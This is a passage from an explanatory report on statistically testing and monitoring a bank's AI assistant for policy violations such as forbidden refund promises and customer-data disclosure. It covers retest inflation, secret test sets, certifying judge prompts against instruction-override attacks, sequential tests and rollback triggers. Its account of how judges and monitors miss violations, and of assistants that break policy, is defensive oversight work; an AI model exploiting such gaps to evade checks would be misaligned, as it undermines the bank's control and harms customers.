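| Share of relevant conversations in which a disclosure is possible | Limit within that group | Clean cases needed at 95% confidence |
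|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 60,000 | 179,743 |
| 10% | 1 in 6,000 | 17,973 |
| 1% | 1 in 600 | 1,796 |

At 1%, the group contains about five conversations a month. The bank could test the assistant on 1,796 invented cases of this kind, or pass those five conversations to staff. Staff make mistakes too, but with so few cases they might be more careful than a model whose error rate nobody can measure.

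Restricting access can prevent customers from getting data they legitimately need. For example, a daughter with power of attorney may want to ask about her father's pension payments, and an assistant limited to her own records can't help. The bank could add a separate permission for such cases, but each exception is another way for the access check to fail. The bank should compare the benefit to these customers with the extra testing each exception requires.

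This approach works when a violation requires something that the system can withhold, such as a record or permission to make a payment. It works less well for Clause B, because the assistant needs only words to promise a refund. The bank could have a program look up the tariff and write every sentence about refunds, but customers with unusual questions would get less useful answers. Testing is the more sensible choice for Clause B, because its limit of 1% can be checked with 299 cases if none contains a violation.

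For Clause C, the bank should restrict access with the hard gate and still run the 2,995 cases on the complete system. Those cases are too few to demonstrate a rate as low as 1 in 60,000, but they can reveal a large mistake in the new design, such as a function that bypasses the access check.

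## Repeated tests, new versions and checks after release

A team whose assistant fails a release test will usually try again, and each attempt is another chance to pass by luck. An assistant that breaks Clause B in exactly 1% of refund conversations passes a fresh zero-failure test of 299 cases 5% of the time. If the team may take ten such tests and release the assistant after any pass, the probability of release rises to 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%. The bank can't distinguish a pass on the tenth attempt from a pass on the first unless it also records the nine failures.

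The danger is greatest for assistants close to the limit. An assistant with a true violation rate of 2% passes a single test 0.24% of the time and at least one of ten tests 2.4% of the time.

### What a retest can show

The value of a second test depends on what changed after the first. Suppose nothing changed, and the first 299 cases contained one forbidden promise while 299 new cases contain none. Together, the tests show one violation in 598 cases, which gives an upper bound of 0.79%. But that bound doesn't account for the team running the second test only because the first one failed. If the bank accepts either no violations in 299 cases or at most one in 598, an assistant whose true violation rate is exactly at the limit has a 5.7% chance of passing. If the bank instead ignored a failed first test and counted only the second, the chance would be 9.7%. A two-stage plan can keep the risk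 at 5%, but only if the bank sets it before the first test.

Running the same 299 cases again on an unchanged assistant adds even less. If the assistant makes a forbidden promise in 30% of its answers to one case and never in the others, a rerun will show no violations 70% of the time, even though the assistant is no better.

More often, the team fixes the failures and reruns the same set. An assistant with a violation rate of 3% will fail about nine of the 299 cases. If the developers add instructions that fix only those nine requests, the rerun is clean, but customers with other requests still receive forbidden promises about 3% of the time. This assistant would have a 0.01% chance of passing 299 new cases without a violation. Rerunning the original set is still useful for checking that the fixes worked and that later versions don't undo them.

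In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) distinguishes tests that look for faults from tests used to decide whether to accept a system. The number of repaired faults is a poor guide to the failure rate because some faults almost never occur in use. Removing 100 faults that each cause a failure once in 5,000 years prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

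If the team changes the assistant and tests it on fresh cases, the result is valid for the new version, with a 5% risk of a false pass if that version is at the limit. But if ten versions in a row are at the limit, there is again a 40% chance that at least one passes. The bank therefore has to decide whether its 95% confidence applies to each version separately or to the whole series.

### Which results the bank can pool

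The bank can add up results from different days if the assistant, the mix of conversations and the judging procedure stayed the same, and if it counts every test, including those that found violations. The assistant includes more than the language model. Zhao's list of its parts includes the system prompt, the settings for generating text, the documents the assistant can retrieve, the filters, the stored answers and the rules that decide which model handles a request.

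| What changed | What the earlier results no longer establish | What the bank should do |
|---|---|---|
| Model, prompt, documents, filters or routing | the assistant's violation rate | test the new version |
| Products, customers or season | that the test cases resemble real traffic | reweight the old results or add cases |
| Judge model or its instructions | the judge's error rates | measure the errors again |
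| Wording of the clause | what counts as a violation | relabel the old responses |

Pooling results across versions can hide a serious decline. Suppose the old version completed five tests of 299 cases without a violation, and the new version has nine violations in its first 299. The pooled result is nine in 1,794, with a 95% upper bound of 0.87%, so the assistant appears to meet the 1% limit. But the new version's observed rate is 3%, with a 95% lower bound of 1.6%. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) describes the same problem in engineering: the more data there is on the old system, the more slowly the estimate moves to the new system's failure rate. It recommends estimating how the change affects reliability, which requires expert judgement.

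Safety engineers sometimes count past use as evidence of safety. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) quotes a recommendation that software at the two most demanding safety levels should have a million hours of operation and at least two years' experience, with detailed documentation of even minor changes. A bank could reasonably pool test results from before and after a change to the colour of its chat window, but it should start again from zero when it introduces a new system prompt.

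### A secret test set and a divided error allowance

To make overfitting harder, the bank can give developers one set of cases to work with and hold back another for release decisions. Once developers have seen which held-back cases the assistant failed, the bank has to replace the entire set, including the cases the assistant passed. Suppose the bank replaced only the nine cases that the 3% assistant failed. If the assistant answered the other 290 as before, it would need to pass only the nine new cases, and it would pass all nine 76% of the time without any improvement.

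Fresh cases do not remove the risk from repeated attempts, so the bank also needs to divide its 5% error allowance among the attempts, much as it would among clauses. With ten planned attempts, each gets 0.5%. If the bank doesn't know how many attempts there will be, it can use half the remaining allowance each time (2.5% on the first, 1.25% on the second, and so on), so that the total never exceeds 5%.

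| Attempt | Clean cases needed, equal shares of ten | Clean cases needed, half the remainder each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 528 | 368 |
| 2 | 528 | 437 |
| 3 | 528 | 505 |
| 10 | 528 | 988 |

The second method suits a team that expects to pass within two or three attempts. It also makes each retry more demanding than the last, which gives the team a reason to fix the assistant properly before trying again.

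When the candidates have a natural order, the bank may not have to divide the allowance. *When Does Learning to Stop Help* (2026), a study of when reasoning models can stop early, tests settings from the most cautious to the most aggressive, each at the full error level, and stops at the first failure. The bank could do this with five versions of the assistant, each freer to discuss refunds than the last. It would approve a bad version only if the first bad one it reached passed the test, which happens at most 5% of the time. The bank must fix the order in advance and can't continue after a failure.

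### When the search adapts to the test

Developers learn something about a secret test set even from a pass or fail result. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) study this problem in AI agents that repeatedly modify a system and keep the changes that score better on a fixed benchmark. A useless change can score better because it was the luckiest of several candidates, because the agent tried for many rounds, or because the agent adapted later changes to earlier results on the same cases. Standard corrections for multiple tests account for the first two problems but not the third.

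Their method, REUSE, tells the agent only which change it accepted, if any. The agent's next proposals can then depend on the test cases only through the list of past decisions. For any particular list, the next proposals would be the same whichever cases the test set contained, so an ordinary statistical test is valid. REUSE protects against every possible list by giving each comparison this share of the total error α:

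δ = α · wₜ · vₚ / (C(t − 1, p) · Kᵖ⁺¹)

Here t is the round, p is the number of changes accepted so far, and K is the number of candidates per round. There are C(t − 1, p) · Kᵖ possible lists of past decisions, and the extra K covers the current candidates. The weights wₜ = 1/[t(t + 1)] and vₚ = 1/[(p + 1)(p + 2)] keep the total within α.

By this argument, if the bank tests one version at a time and stops at the first pass, it can reuse the same secret cases and divide the 5% over the attempts, because only a list of failures can precede each attempt. This holds provided the developers learn only that they failed. If the bank keeps using the set for monthly releases, there are 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible lists before the twelfth decision. With REUSE's weights, a set of 1,812 cases would be enough for zero-failure tests all year, whereas fresh sets with equal shares would require 12 × 546 = 6,552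 cases. Reuse therefore reduces the work of writing cases but can greatly increase the number of false fails. A good assistant with a violation rate of 0.1% would complete all 1,812 cases without a violation only 16% of the time, compared with 58% for 546 cases.

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a program that classifies forest land by its tree cover. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model proposed up to eight changes. The researchers ran 30 searches for each test-set size and used 50,000 other examples to check whether the accepted changes were real improvements.

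| Rule for accepting a change | False acceptances (2,000 test examples) | Final gain in percentage points | False acceptances (10,000 test examples) | Final gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best observed score | 75 of about 390 | 7.04 | 71 of about 426 | 7.19 |
| 5% error for every comparison | 4 of about 192 | 6.45 | 3 of about 243 | 7.23 |
| Equal shares of 5% | 0 of about 39 | 2.35 | 0 of about 195 | 6.90 |
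| REUSE | 0 of about 96 | 7.02 | 0 of about 177 | 7.19 |

The worst rule in the study, which kept a population of good candidates, made 89 false acceptances, or 20.7% of the total, with the smaller test set. The equal-shares rule made none even though it doesn't correct for adaptation, so the experiment doesn't show that REUSE's extra correction was necessary. REUSE probably gained more than equal shares because it uses more of its error allowance early. In the first round, it gives each comparison 1/32 of the total allowance, compared with 1/1,600 under equal shares.

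Choosing the best observed score produced almost the same final gain as REUSE, so the false acceptances did little lasting damage in this task. But at a bank, customers would have used each worse version until the next one replaced it.

### Choosing the best of several judge prompts

The bank faces the same selection problem when it tries several prompts for its judge and keeps the best. Suppose it wants a judge that misses at most 20% of forbidden promises. If it tests one prompt on 100 planted violations, it can accept up to 13 misses at 95% confidence. If it tests 20 prompts that each have a true miss rate of exactly 20%, and the results are independent, there is a 62% chance that at least one misses 13 or fewer.

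*Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called CPS that corrects for this. CPS generates 20 prompts from training data, then uses separate cases to calculate a Clopper-Pearson upper bound on each prompt's miss rate. Each bound gets a twentieth of the error allowance. Among the prompts whose bound is below the limit, CPS chooses the one that lets through the most harmless requests. For the bank, each prompt would get an allowance of 0.25% and could miss at most nine of the 100 planted violations and still qualify.

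The researchers tested limits of 10%, 20% and 30% on attacks that try to override a model's instructions, with a total error allowance of 10%. Every prompt that CPS certified stayed within its limit on new test cases, but CPS could not certify any prompt in four of the 12 settings. A second method, CRISP, rewrites prompts in response to earlier results and limits how much information about the held-back cases reaches the search. It found a certified prompt in all 12 settings, but some of these prompts blocked many harmless requests. One prompt, certified at the 10% limit, let through only 58% of them.

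These limits are much looser than the bank's limits for the assistant, but the method works for choosing a judge model, where a known miss rate of 20% may be acceptable. The certificate is no longer valid when the mix of attacks, the users or the judge model changes. It also doesn't cover an attacker who keeps trying until one request gets through.

### Stopping a test early

Waiting for the end of a fixed test can waste cases when the answer is already clear. The statistician Abraham Wald developed a sequential test for factory inspection that updates the evidence after every item. For Clause B, the bank could compare an assistant with a 0.3% violation rate with one at the 1% limit:

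R = (0.997 / 0.99)^(clean cases) · (0.003 / 0.01)^(violations)

R is the probability of the results at a true violation rate of 0.3% divided by their probability at 1%. Each clean case raises R by about 0.7%, and each violation cuts it to 30% of its previous value. The bank releases the assistant if R reaches 20, rejects it if R falls to 1/20, and otherwise runs another case. The risk of releasing an assistant with a true rate of 1% is then at most 5%, as is the risk of rejecting one with a true rate of 0.3%.

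With no violations, the assistant passes after 426 cases, and each violation adds about 171 clean cases to the number required. Three violations within the first 90 cases lead to rejection. An assistant with a true rate of 0.3% needs about 800 cases on average, compared with 1,312 in the fixed test with the same two risks. If the true rate is around 0.6%, between the two rates the test compares, the test takes over 1,000 cases on average and can take far longer. The bank should set a maximum beforehand and hold the release if the test reaches that number without a decision.

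BSI's international standard *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* is meant mainly for samples from production processes and assumes that defects occur independently. If one fault in an item may cause others, it advises inspectors to classify the whole item as conforming or nonconforming. The bank already does this by counting each conversation once.

### Bounds that allow repeated looks

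An ordinary upper bound is valid when it is calculated once, after a number of cases fixed in advance. Suppose the bank recalculates the bound after every case and releases the assistant as soon as the bound falls below 1%. The assistant can pass after 299 cases with no violations, 473 with one, 628 with two or 773 with three. An assistant with a true violation rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing at the first of these points, but a 10.7% chance of passing at one of the four. This chance keeps rising if the test continues.

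An e-process avoids this. It is a running score that starts at 1 and is never negative. If the hypothesis under test is true, the expected score is at most 1 whenever the tester decides to stop, so the probability of the score ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. Wald's ratio R has this property for the hypothesis that the violation rate is at least 1%. At exactly 1%, the average factor per case is 0.99 × (0.997 / 0.99) + 0.01 × 0.3 = 1, and at higher rates it is less than 1. To be able to check the results after every case, the tester needs 426 clean cases instead of 299.

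*CELEUS* (2026) applies e-processes to language models. It uses them to test every possible error rate and keeps the rates that the results have not ruled out. With at least 95% probability, every one of the resulting intervals contains the true rate, so the tester can stop at any point. To save effort, the method selects informative cases and uses an easier-to-obtain estimate for those nobody has judged yet. It then reweights the results to avoid bias. It reached its target precision with 54% to 62% fewer judged cases than the alternatives.

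The method draws cases from a fixed pool, so the interval must be wider for the result to apply beyond that pool. For a pool of N cases, the method adds √(ln(2 / α₂) / (2N)) to each side of the interval, where α₂ is the part of the error allowance reserved for this step. With 10,000 cases and α₂ = 2.5%, this adds 1.5 percentage points to each side, which is more than the limit for Clause B. *CELEUS* is therefore more useful for measuring average performance than for checking that violations are rare.

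These bounds remain valid however many times testers check the results, provided the cases are new and the version doesn't change. Jawad and colleagues point out that changing the version while reusing the same cases is a different problem, so an e-process can't replace a secret test set.

### Live traffic as a continuing test

After release, real conversations provide new cases every day. If staff read all 500 conversations a month to which Clause C applies, they will have read 3,000 after six months. If none contains a disclosure, the upper bound is just under 0.1%. This bound holds only if staff catch every disclosure and the model, its prompt and the mix of customers stay the same. A bank that changes the assistant every month never has more than 500 conversations from one version, so even if none contains a disclosure, the upper bound is 0.6%.

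If something did change, six clean months still put an upper limit on the average rate over the period, but the current rate could be higher. Suppose an assistant never disclosed anything for five months, and an update then raised its rate to 0.6%. It would still have a 5% chance of a clean sixth month.

Reading everything is much more work for Clause B, which applies to 8,000 conversations a month. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, monitors a much larger volume. Each day, it estimates the share of views that went to content breaking a policy. A risk model scores the content, and the system draws a random sample in which popular and risky items are more likely to appear. A language model then labels the sample, and people check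 some of the labels. The estimate corrects for the unequal chances of selection:

prevalence = Σ(views · violation / p) / Σ(views / p)

Here p is the item's probability of selection in one draw, and "violation" is 1 if the item violates the policy and 0 if it doesn't. In three policy areas, this sampling yielded 6 to 11 times as many violations per label as sampling by views alone.

The bank can use the same formula with each conversation counted once. Suppose its risk model marks 800 of the 8,000 refund conversations as risky, and each of these is nine times as likely to be drawn as each of the rest. About half of 400 draws will then be risky conversations. If reviewers find 16 forbidden promises among 200 risky draws and none among the other 200, the unweighted rate is 4%, but the weighted estimate is 0.8%. Its standard error is 0.21 percentage points, compared with 0.45 for a plain random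 sample of 400.

Dobi and colleagues report 95% intervals of 1.96 standard errors on each side, which here gives 0.4% to 1.2%. The upper end is too low because the plus-or-minus formula again fails when a sample contains no violations, as with the 200 ordinary draws. The exact upper bound for those conversations is 1.5%, and they make up 90% of the traffic, so they alone could add 1.3 points to the overall rate. This is less of a problem for Pinterest, which labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for the policies in the paper, though the researchers acknowledge that daily intervals are wide for rare violations.

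The paper also gives the Rogan-Gladen correction for labelling errors, but Pinterest prefers to leave its main figure uncorrected and monitor the labeller's error rates separately. The uncorrected figure is suitable for detecting trends, because a constant false-alarm rate raises every day's figure by about the same amount, but it is not suitable for checking a limit of 1%.

Pinterest's system alerts the person on call when the weekly average changes by more than a preset amount. For the three policies, it can reliably detect changes as small as 5% to 6.5% of the usual level. The bank has far fewer conversations, so even if it reviewed every refund conversation, it would see only about 19 forbidden promises a week at a violation rate of 1%. It could then reliably detect only a near-doubling from one week to the next. Dobi and colleagues say that judgement calls and changing topics often cause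 more daily variation than sampling does, so more labels don't always make the figure more reliable.

### When to roll back

A rollback returns customers to an earlier version or switches off the function that caused the problem. The bank should set the triggers before release, when nobody yet has a reason to explain away bad results. For Clause C, one confirmed disclosure should be enough, because the same fault could expose another customer the next day. A single disclosure doesn't prove that the assistant is over the limit, since an assistant exactly at the limit discloses data in 39% of months.

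Clause B's 1% limit allows 80 forbidden promises a month. An assistant exactly at the limit would exceed 80 in nearly half of all months, so the rollback threshold should be higher. With a threshold of 96, that assistant would trigger a rollback in about 4% of months. An assistant with a true rate of 1.5% would reach the threshold in 99% of months, and one with a true rate of 1.2% would reach it in about half.

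| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| One confirmed disclosure under Clause C | switch off the function or roll back, then investigate |
| 40 forbidden promises within seven days | roll back immediately |
| 96 or more in a month | roll back |
| 81 to 95 in a month | stop new releases and run a fresh test |
| No monitoring results for a day | find the cause and review that day's conversations |

The weekly trigger is for sudden faults. If an update raised the violation rate to 5%, the assistant would make about 13 forbidden promises a day and reach 40 in three days. An assistant at the limit would almost never make 40 in a week. These figures assume that the bank finds every violation. If its review catches only 80% of them, the bank will count about 64 a month from an assistant at the limit, and it has to lower the thresholds to match.

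Unused allowance should expire at the end of the month. Otherwise, an assistant that made 20 forbidden promises a month from January to November could make 740 in December and still stay within the annual total.

Monthly checks are repeated tests, so the chance of a false alarm accumulates. If each check has a 4% false-alarm rate, an assistant exactly at the limit has about a 40% chance of at least one unnecessary rollback in a year. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) addresses this with confidence sequences, which are series of bounds that all hold at once with a stated probability. They allow continuous monitoring without increasing the false-alarm rate, and the method gives a warning only when a change makes the model noticeably worse. A surge of questions about a new card would not trigger a warning if the assistant answered them correctly.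 Small increases in risk take longer to detect. In *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), the expected delay varies inversely with the size of the increase.

A rollback also requires a previous version that still complies with the policy. If the bank has changed its tariff since the previous release, the old assistant may promise refunds that the new tariff excludes. The bank should rerun the current Clause B test on the previous version whenever the tariff changes, and keep a simpler fallback, such as passing refund questions to staff, in case that version fails.
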